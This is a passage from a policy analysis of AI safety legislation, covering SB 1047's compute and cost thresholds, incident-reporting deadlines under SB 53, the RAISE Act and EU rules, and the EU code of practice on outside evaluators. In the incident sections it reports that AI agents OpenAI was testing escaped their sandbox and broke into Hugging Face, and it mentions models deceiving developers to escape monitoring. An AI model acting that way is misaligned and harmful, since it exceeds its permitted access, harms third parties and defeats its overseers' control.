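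The division closely follows what each company sells. Meta publishes weights. Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when more people do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for access to their best models, and a free rival of similar quality would take customers from them. Each group would probably have taken the same position whether or not open weights were dangerous, so the list of names is weak evidence about the danger. Microsoft is a partial exception because it holds a large stake in OpenAI, but it also rents out computers on which people run open models. The absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from the list doesn't prove that they want a ban, and Google and OpenAI have published weights for some of their less powerful models.

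The signatories' arguments are more useful than knowing who signed. They predicted that bans would push innovation abroad, but they have no special ability to forecast this. They also argued that open weights let researchers around the world examine a model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards. Researchers outside the companies can assess this claim, and many rely on open models for such work. But the benefit has to be weighed against the problem the AI Alliance described, because a developer who learns of a weakness can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the old one.

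According to The News International, the coalition also accepted that open weights carry distinct risks. This concession goes somewhat against the coalition's own interests, and it narrows the disagreement to whether a ban is the right response.

### What a $100 million training run takes

Ramaswamy's other main objection was to the bill's size thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. Wiener had argued that the dollar threshold left start-ups out. Ramaswamy called it "largely meaningless" because the training costs of even early-stage AI start-ups "routinely exceed" it.

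A rough calculation shows how much a company would have to spend. Suppose a chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $140 million

This is the cost of the computing power for one model, excluding salaries, offices, data and other models. As evidence, Ramaswamy said that many start-ups, including several his firm had invested in, had raised well over $100 million from investors to fund training. But the amount a company raises is not the amount it spends on one training run.

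Suppose a start-up raises $150 million and spends 60% of it, or $90 million, on computing power. If half of that goes to experiments and smaller models, it has $45 million left for its largest run. At the prices above, this buys about 3.2 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold. A start-up that divided its money the same way would have to raise over $460 million to train a covered model.

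The result depends on the assumed price, but the conclusion about start-ups doesn't.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Does a model just above 10^26 count as covered? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $69 million | No, it costs too little |
| $2 | $139 million | Yes |
| $4 | $278 million | Yes |

At any price, a company had to spend more than $100 million on a single model's initial training before the main test applied.

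Ramaswamy's own figures also undermine his claim. He counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. A $100 million run at $2 an hour would reach about 7 × 10^25 operations. If early-stage start-ups routinely made such runs, his list should have included many models, some of them from start-ups. Companies don't always disclose their compute, so the list may have been incomplete, but it would have to have missed many models for his claim to hold.

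Ramaswamy also compared those models with the wrong threshold. He compared the total compute of models trained from scratch with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. Passing it did not make any of the three a covered model. The AI Alliance, which was on his side, wrote that no openly available model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

### Fine-tuning and falling prices

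Ramaswamy was right that the fine-tuning rule lacked a minimum cost. At the time of his letter, any company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations took on a developer's duties. At $2 an hour this would have cost about $42 million, so few start-ups were at immediate risk. But prices fall, and at a quarter of that price a company could have crossed the threshold for about $10 million. The bill also let a state agency change the number of operations starting in 2027. The California Legislature met Ramaswamy's objection in the final version by adding a minimum fine-tuning cost of $10 million.

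But he went further, claiming that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill put its duties on developers, and under the definition in the June analysis, a developer had to have trained or fine-tuned a model with enough compute to pass a threshold. A start-up that adapted Llama to answer customers' questions would have created a derivative without becoming a developer.

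Ramaswamy also argued that Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, made it virtually certain that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of start-ups. This argument doesn't work against a limit of $100 million, though it would be a good one against a limit based on compute alone, because 10^26 operations get cheaper every year. If the price of computing power halves, a company that spends $60 million gets twice as many operations but is still under the dollar limit. Legislators had added that limit on 5 June and linked it to inflation, and the agency had no power to lower it.

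His historical example was the American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. The example is a fair warning that fixed technical limits go out of date. But those controls were based on a machine's speed, while SB 1047 counted the total operations in a training run. An iPhone 14, running at the 15.8 trillion operations a second that Ramaswamy cites, would need about 200,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

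A dollar limit has its own drawback. Suppose a company trains a model for $140 million and has to comply. Two years later, when computing power costs half as much, a competitor trains an equally capable model for $70 million and doesn't have to. If the first model was dangerous enough to need testing, so is the second. As computing gets cheaper, a dollar limit keeps start-ups exempt, but it also exempts more powerful models. A legislature can't fully avoid both burdening start-ups and exempting powerful models with one fixed number.

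### How many models passed the thresholds

Ramaswamy predicted that the number of covered models would "likely at least triple within the year", because the compute used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a company whose largest run used 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about ten months. He started from a count of three models that were not actually covered, but he was right to expect fast growth.

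Epoch AI, the research group whose database Ramaswamy cited, later counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. That level is a third of the one he used, so the count is not an exact test of his forecast. Epoch projected in 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed SB 1047's 10^26 threshold by 2026, and over 200 by 2030. A law with a fixed compute threshold and no other condition would therefore have gone from covering almost nobody to covering a sizeable industry within a few years.

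Some of those models come from young companies. By Epoch's estimate, xAI passed 10^26 operations with Grok 3 in February 2025, when the company was about two years old, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors. But xAI had raised $6 billion in a single funding round in May 2024 and could afford to write a safety plan and test its model, so it is weak evidence that SB 1047 would burden small businesses.

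### Compute as a measure of risk

The business coalition made its better criticism in the California Chamber of Commerce's August alert. It argued that the bill equated a model's size with its risk, and so would regulate some harmless large models while missing harmful ones that were cheaper and more efficient.

Later events support this. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 still performed better on most tests. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by spending heavily on later training stages, in which a model learns to reason through problems, than by enlarging the initial pre-training run. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but exempted the more capable GPT-5.

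The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, and Epoch expected the decline to reverse as OpenAI acquired more chips. But even one exception among leading models shows that more compute doesn't always mean more capability. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it spend longer on each answer, and neither adds to its training compute.

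The coalition wanted lawmakers to define covered models by capability instead. In principle this is the better test, since a law about catastrophic harm should apply to models that could cause it. But developers learn what a model can do by training and testing it, and they have to know beforehand whether the duties apply. In the spring, the same coalition had argued that nobody could certify a model's capabilities in advance. Until June, the bill had included a partial capability test, which covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. The AI Alliance had complained that this test relied on "undefined benchmarks". Opponents had thus objected to both available methods, and legislators had kept the one that a company could apply before training.

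### Why laws still start with compute

Compute remains a useful threshold for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training and confirm it afterwards from its own logs. It is also hard to hide completely, since a large run needs a data centre and a lot of electricity. It also roughly separates companies that can afford safety tests from those that can't.

The threshold only has to identify which models someone should examine first, not which ones are dangerous. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them above the threshold, and thoroughly testing one costs $2 million. Testing every model would cost $2 billion, but testing only the 20 would cost $40 million. If three of the 1,000 are dangerous and two of those are above the threshold, testing the 20 would find two of the three dangerous models for 2% of the cost. The third would be missed, which is a reason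 to add another way of identifying models rather than to abandon the threshold.

The EU has done roughly this. A provider whose model exceeds the AI Act's compute threshold can argue that it doesn't carry systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that does. This addresses both parts of the coalition's criticism but gives officials more discretion. Ramaswamy had also complained that California's agency could change the thresholds without adequate limits on its power.

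American legislators have more often added a revenue test. SB 53 counts operations and also reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as does New York's RAISE Act. Lieu and Moran dropped the count of operations and combined thresholds of $100 million in compute spending and $500 million in revenue.

A revenue test protects start-ups more directly than any limit on training costs. It also helps public bodies, charities and groups of researchers, which sell little or nothing and so would escape the heavier duties. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face raised the concern with Fortune that these groups might also train models large enough for SB 1047 to cover (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Lieu and Moran's bill also explicitly exempts academic and non-commercial use.

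However, revenue is an even worse measure of danger than compute. A laboratory that raises several billion dollars and trains a leading model before it sells anything would be exempt from the heavier duties, though having no customers would not make its model safer. Legislators have accepted this gap partly to answer the complaint about start-ups, which in 2024 was based on confusing money raised with money spent on one model.

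## How fast to report a safety incident

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for 15 days. It wrote that, based on its "experience deploying AI models", a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract the people responding to a potential incident than to help. Anthropic listed this among its minor requests, well below its proposal to limit enforcement before harm occurs.

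The claim is based on experience, but Anthropic didn't describe an incident, say how many people had responded to it or estimate how long a report would have taken them. A legislator could not confirm the claim from public sources, because outsiders can't watch a company handle an incident. To test it, she could ask for the company's records of past incidents and check when its staff knew each fact that a report would require. She could also look at industries that already work under 72-hour deadlines, and at how AI developers behave when another government sets them a short one.

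How much a report distracts people depends mostly on its length. Suppose ten people each work 12 hours a day for three days to contain an incident, a total of 360 hours. A half-page notice that takes two hours to write would use less than 1% of that time, while a full investigation report that takes 120 hours would use a third of it.

### What starts the clock and what the first report contains

Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline in the final text of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. SB 53 allows 15 days, according to the reporting section reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, sets the deadline at 72 hours. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the final version kept that deadline.

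The table compares these with the EU's code of practice and two older European laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data, and the NIS2 Directive covers cyber incidents at companies such as cloud providers and power suppliers.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | What the first report must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | 72 hours | The reporting clause sets no minimum |
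| SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether it involved internal use of a model |
| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief in it | 72 hours | The same four items |
| EU code | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Seven items, including the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response, as far as it knows them |
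| GDPR | The company becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours | The nature and rough scale of the breach, likely consequences, the response and a contact; the rest can follow in phases |
| NIS2 | The company becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller notice | The early warning covers only whether the company suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries |

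SB 53 and the RAISE Act also set a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer who discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither law lists what that warning must contain.

The event that starts the reporting period can matter as much as the number of days allowed. Suppose a developer notices strange activity on the 1st of the month, has good reason to believe by the 3rd that a reportable incident has occurred, and confirms it on the 10th. Under the RAISE Act, the report is due three days after the 3rd, on the 6th. If "discovering" an incident under SB 53 means confirming it, the report is due 15 days after the 10th, on the 25th. The due dates are 19 days apart, although the time limits differ by only 12.

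Three of the four items that California and New York require are easy to write down. The fourth, an explanation of why the incident qualifies, takes legal judgment. But New York's deadline doesn't start running until the developer at least reasonably believes the incident qualifies, so it should already have reasons to give. Both laws let the developer amend its report later. Under the EU code, the first report must include much more, though the developer can note which facts it doesn't yet have. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

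The older laws are the best evidence that 72 hours is workable for a large company. Any developer with European users has to meet the GDPR's 72-hour deadline when it loses their personal data. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will receive reports under the RAISE Act, has for years required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. A developer could fairly object that a stolen customer database is a familiar event, while its staff might need weeks to understand why a model misbehaved. But both the GDPR and the RAISE Act require only a first account within 72 hours.

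The rules also differ in which incidents they cover. SB 1047 covered incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of catastrophic harm, even if nobody was hurt. Examples included a model acting on its own, stolen weights and a critical failure of the developer's controls. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover four categories of incident, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

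A broad definition of "safety incident" produces more reports, many about events that turn out to be minor. Anthropic's concern about distraction therefore applied more strongly to SB 1047, which had the broader definition, than it does to the RAISE Act, though both allow 72 hours to report.

### What developers accepted later

In August 2024 Anthropic still called SB 1047's notice periods "overly short", though probably manageable. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, writing that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

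Anthropic's endorsement was consistent with its earlier objection, because SB 53 gave it the 15 days it had asked for. The law's only shorter deadline is the 24-hour rule, which appears among the amendments in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing. Anthropic's summary of the bill mentions only the 15 days, so its endorsement is little evidence of how burdensome it thought a 24-hour duty would be.

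The EU code is a better test because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and requires a longer first report than California does. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter contains the reporting deadlines. Meta has not signed.

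A company may sign the code without finding its deadlines easy to meet. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay whether or not they sign, and the code allows for exceptional circumstances. The Commission has been able to fine companies only since 2 August 2026, so it has little experience of enforcement. Still, Anthropic accepted a duty to describe the chain of events behind a cyberattack within five days of learning that its model was involved. If that duty is tolerable, having to send a few sentences within three days can't be much worse.

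OpenAI has also changed its position on California's rules. In August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. About a month earlier, OpenAI had learned that its own models had broken into another company, according to Fortune (2026).

### Two incidents of 2026

That company was Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes the intrusion, which agents OpenAI was testing carried out from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own and said so publicly the next day.

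The second incident involved an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal was accessed on 18 June, the access was discovered in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

The next table applies each deadline to both incidents, as if every rule had covered them. The deadlines for Hugging Face are counted from 20 July. Those for the Medicare portal are counted from 31 August, the last day the incident could have been discovered, so they are the latest dates a report could have been due.

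| Deadline | Hugging Face: report due | Medicare portal: latest date due |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (SB 53 and RAISE Act, imminent danger; NIS2 early warning) | 21 July | 1 September |
| 2 days (EU code, critical infrastructure) | 22 July | 2 September |
| 72 hours (SB 1047, RAISE Act, GDPR, NIS2 fuller notice) | 23 July | 3 September |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 25 July | 5 September |
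| 10 days (EU code, death) | 30 July | 10 September |
| 15 days (SB 53; EU code, other serious harm) | 4 August | 15 September |

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July came in time for every deadline. A public post isn't a filing with a state agency, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. A legal deadline counted from 20 July would therefore have changed little.

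Counting from an earlier date could change the result. Mission Local reported that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity had been a reportable incident, even a 15-day deadline would have expired by 15 June, almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it was reportable. The outside investigators OpenAI let in looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had acted on what it knew.

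In the Medicare case, the discovery came in August and notice was given on 10 September. That would have missed the 72-hour and five-day deadlines whatever the date of discovery, and the 15-day deadline if the discovery came before 26 August. A deadline would therefore have made a difference here, and a short one would have done so more reliably.

But most of the delay came before anyone discovered the incident. The government heard about it 84 days after the access, and between 44 and 74 of those days passed before discovery, depending on the date of discovery in August. Even a report made within an hour of discovery would have reached the government at least six weeks after the access.

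A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make companies discover incidents sooner, and it may give them a slight incentive not to look. New York's reasonable-belief trigger helps only if someone has already seen the relevant facts. To shorten the delay before discovery, legislators could require developers to check their agents' activity logs on a fixed schedule. A weekly check might have found the Medicare access by 25 June.

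The report also has to reach whoever is at risk. SB 53 lets California's officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. Even a report that reached California's officials on time might not have reached the Australian government.

### An incident that California's law did not cover

The reporting deadline in California's SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

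The law excludes only safety tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, as Arnold and Llerena note, so the exclusion does not cover its test, although KQED reported that it expressly did. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet was a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They also consider the law circular, because a company may need the results of an investigation to know whether it has to report, but the point of reporting is to produce that information.

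An earlier version of SB 53 might have covered the incident. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as covering any loss of control over a model that damaged someone's "rights in money or property". The final law requires death or bodily injury. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would also have covered the intrusion. That is plausible, because the agents acted on their own and OpenAI's controls failed, but the state would still have had to show that the risk of catastrophic harm had increased.

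For this incident, the definition was a more important question for legislators than the deadline. The definition determined whether California received a report, while the choice between 72 hours and 15 days made no difference.

### A short notice and a full report

Anthropic's objection is sound if the first report has to be a full one. OpenAI and its outside investigators published their detailed reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. Even the 15 days Anthropic wanted would not have been enough to produce reports that detailed.

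The objection is weak when a rule requires only a brief first notice. California's form requires little more than a date and a short description, and OpenAI published a summary of what had happened a day after making the connection. This is only one case, and OpenAI was under unusual pressure because the victim had already gone public. The announcement may also have taken people away from more urgent work. But the case shows that a developer can describe a serious incident before fully understanding it.

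Arnold and Llerena want companies to report much more, so their partial agreement with Anthropic carries some weight. They accept that many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion, may not need rapid reporting, and that a relaxed timetable lets staff concentrate on the response. Where a quick report would interfere with that response, they suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report after the company resolves the incident.

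Even a short notice can be delayed if lawyers fear that an early mistake will be used against the company. SB 1047's reporting clause did not address that fear, because it didn't limit what the state could expect in the first report or mention corrections. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do both, and they exempt the reports from public-records requests. In 2024, legislators could have answered Anthropic similarly, by keeping the 72-hour deadline and specifying a short form. Anthropic could then have asked for more time for the full report, where its experience gave it a better case.

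## The EU code of practice: outside evaluators and training-data summaries

The EU code that sets the five-day and fifteen-day reporting deadlines also requires developers of the most powerful models to let outside evaluators test those models. The AI Act separately requires every provider to publish a summary of its training data. Meta called an early draft of the code unworkable, and other companies raised narrower complaints, but most of Meta's main American rivals signed the final text.

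### How experts and companies wrote the code

The AI Act states its duties in general terms. For example, it requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models but does not specify who should do the testing. The code is non-binding and explains how providers can meet such duties, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and finished on 10 July.

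In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises companies that sign the code less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance with the AI Act in some other way. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

The AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that they were the code's "main addressees". *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that about 350 of the nearly 400 participating organisations had no access to these workshops. In the large meetings, they submitted questions beforehand, voted on them and couldn't unmute themselves. Sources told the investigators that nobody circulated the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them.

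Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. The other stakeholders were more numerous but did not have greater access. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that by June a few leading American companies had also held bilateral meetings and seen the latest text when others had not. Nemitz had recently retired from the Commission, and Oueslati worked for a think tank that studies AI governance.

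These critics all wanted a stricter code, and Corporate Europe Observatory relied partly on anonymous sources. But the Commission itself announced the workshops, and holding them was sensible because developers knew most about the tests. Keeping the minutes from everyone else was harder to justify, because an academic who never learned what a company had said about a test couldn't dispute it.

The companies also coordinated. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the list of risks that providers must assess to an optional list. The chairs made the change in the third draft. A regulator should count the two requests as roughly one opinion.

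### What Meta, Google and Microsoft said about the drafts

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, criticised the code at a company event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, when the second draft was current. Nover, in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*, quotes him as saying it imposed "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements". Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025), which took the remark from Bloomberg, quotes it as "unworkable and infeasible". Meta's *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation* (2025) summarises the event briefly, without a transcript, so it doesn't show whether he said "technically".

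The difference matters because a company might call a rule infeasible for legal or commercial reasons. In either version, the phrase doesn't identify a requirement that an engineer could try to meet. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was expressing a policy preference when he called the code a "step in the wrong direction".

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the same draft in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He predicted that some people would call the draft impossible to comply with and others would call it toothless, and he placed himself "somewhere in between". He thought the drafts were becoming more specific and coherent. His view is useful evidence against Kaplan's because he knew how a frontier developer works and no longer spoke for one.

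Microsoft's objections were much easier to assess. Its German subsidiary sent the country's economics ministry a paper on each draft, on 10 February and 8 April, according to an entry in Germany's public lobbying register, the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). In the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models, along with time, computing power and engineering support. It said this went far beyond existing practice, in which selected assessors are admitted under strict conditions.

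If, as that sentence indicates, developers already admitted selected assessors before or after release, outside evaluation was feasible, and the dispute was about how many evaluators to admit and on what terms.

### From the third draft to the final text

The chairs' first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office and others, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. By March 2025, outside testing was "fiercely contested", according to the think tank interface (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft was considerably weaker overall than the first, but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

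In its April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft went through that draft measure by measure. The final text appears in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| Third draft, as Microsoft described it | What Microsoft wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment before and after release | Make it optional, and encourage it only if the model adds risk, the provider lacks expertise and it can find assessors | Required before release, unless the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one or the provider can't find qualified evaluators |
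| An emphasis on access to the model's inner workings, and to data and computing power | More flexible methods, such as rewards for outsiders who report flaws | "Adequate" access, including to inner workings "as appropriate" and to the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a PhD | Leave them optional until standards exist | Indicative qualifications, with equivalent experience as an alternative to a PhD |
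| Detailed plans and risk forecasts for a model within four weeks of notifying the Commission | Remove them, since training is often unfinished by then | The company's general safety framework within four weeks, and a full risk assessment before release |
| Harmful manipulation among the risks that providers must assess | Make it optional | Still on the mandatory list |

Microsoft's objection to the four-week deadline resembles Anthropic's complaint that SB 1047 made developers specify tests too early. The drafters dealt with it much as California's legislators had, by asking for a general plan early and specific results later.

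The final text's rules on outside evaluators come close to two of Microsoft's three conditions, but they make outside assessment compulsory unless an exception applies. Microsoft wanted it only encouraged, and only when all three conditions were met. The code also doesn't let a company avoid outside assessment by arguing that its own staff are good enough. This is the most important difference, because the largest developers would nearly always have claimed sufficient expertise.

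### How the duty and its exceptions work

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. For each systemic risk, both the company's own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. The company can't store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. This makes it harder for a company to learn the questions and train the next version to pass.

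To qualify for the exception for "similarly safe" models, a new model must be compared with a reference model. A model can serve as the reference if it went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, even if no outsider had ever tested it. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must pose no materially different danger, score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk.

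The exception should rarely apply when a company releases a more capable flagship, because the new model will score higher. It is mainly useful for smaller or cheaper versions. SB 1047's original text had a similar comparison, which helped frontier companies just as little.

But providers may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, and these could add up. Suppose each of ten successive models scores 2% higher than the one before. The last will score 22% higher than the original, since 1.02^10 is about 1.22. A newer model can be a reference only if it has completed the full assessment process, and the text is unclear about whether a model that skipped outside evaluation meets that condition. The AI Office could prevent this build-up by requiring every reference model either to predate the code or to have undergone outside tests.

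The other exception covers a provider that can't appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues set no minimum fee, so a company could offer poor terms, attract nobody suitable and release its model anyway. To tell whether a search was genuine, an official would have to look at the offer and the applications.

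### Whether there were enough evaluators

Microsoft's best technical argument was that few people outside the companies could assess systemic risks, and that there was no agreed way to tell whether an outside test was valid. A shortage of qualified evaluators was plausible in 2025, and a regulator could have checked for one by asking evaluation groups how many models they could take on.

A rough calculation shows how many teams outside evaluation might need. The code names four risks that every provider of a covered model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Suppose eight developers each release three models a year that need outside evaluation, and each model needs one test per risk. That makes 96 tests a year. If each test occupies a team for 20 business days, the total is 1,920 team-days, which about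 nine teams could cover if each worked 220 days a year.

More teams would be needed in practice, because a team that tests for biological weapons can't simply switch to cyberattacks, and companies often release models at about the same time. But even 30 teams would be a modest expense for companies that can spend over $100 million on a single training run. The argument supports a delay while evaluators hire and train staff, or an exception for companies that look for an evaluator and can't find one, but it doesn't support making outside tests permanently optional. Evaluators also have less reason to expand if companies don't have to buy their tests.

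The objection that there are no agreed standards holds up better. An outside test can miss a danger, and it may give the public false confidence. This limits what the evaluation proves, but the same limit applies to the company's own tests, which Microsoft accepted that providers must run.

Industry bodies called the external assessments in the third draft "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. Calling a duty burdensome implies that it can be done, so they were objecting to the effort or expense. They seem to have cared more about copyright. A non-profit representative who took part told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

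### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. Kaplan wrote that the code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). Both objections are interpretations of the legal text. He also predicted that the code could slow AI progress in Europe and harm European companies (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). These reasons did not include the claim of infeasibility made in February.

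The objection about scope has some merit. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models, but a recital, one of the explanatory notes at its start, allows internal or independent external testing as appropriate. A code that requires outside evaluators goes further. The drafters could reply that the Act requires evaluation to reflect the state of the art, and that the leading developers were already using outside testers. The code is also voluntary, so a company that thinks the drafters went too far can comply with the Act in another way.

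Kaplan was partly right about uncertainty too. The code relies heavily on words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", and states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, found the final version simpler and closer to the Act than the early drafts, but criticised its testing duties as very extensive and vaguely worded. Companies had asked for flexibility. Flexible rules are less likely than precise ones to be impossible for someone to meet, but they leave everyone less sure what counts as compliance.

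A lawyer could judge these points by comparing the two texts, so Meta's expertise in training models gives them no extra weight. The timing also weakens them as an explanation for Meta's refusal to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta announced its refusal in February, months before the final text existed. Corporate Europe Observatory describes a softer position, that Meta wouldn't sign without significant changes. If Nemitz and Oueslati are right, the final wording can't have caused the refusal.

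### Who signed, and what their signatures show

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are the best known. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

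xAI said when it signed that other parts of the Act and code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions overreached. It had therefore accepted the chapter on outside evaluators and rejected those on documentation and copyright. Google announced its decision at the end of July 2025. Walker wrote that the company remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, and mentioned departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. He did not claim that Google would be unable to comply.

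The signatures of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the most informative, because these companies compete directly with Meta and build similar models. If the duty to use outside evaluators had been technically impossible to meet, promising to meet it would have exposed them to enforcement. Microsoft also signed, although the drafters had rejected its request to make outside assessment optional. Most of the smaller signatories add little evidence on this question, since the safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

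The evidence is weaker for Meta, which was publishing its weights. Mistral is a closer comparison because it also publishes weights for many of its models. It signed the code even though it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, so a signature doesn't mean that a company liked the rules. Publishing weights doesn't prevent outside testing before release, and it makes testing easier afterwards.

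Companies that signed the code made a promise about their future conduct, at fairly little risk to themselves. The Commission couldn't fine anyone for the first year, and it said it would treat signatories that fell short during that time as acting in good faith. The wording of the duty also leaves a company considerable room to decide what counts as adequate access. The signatures are therefore good evidence that companies could meet some reasonable reading of the code, but poor evidence that they could meet the strictest reading or that they have done what they promised.

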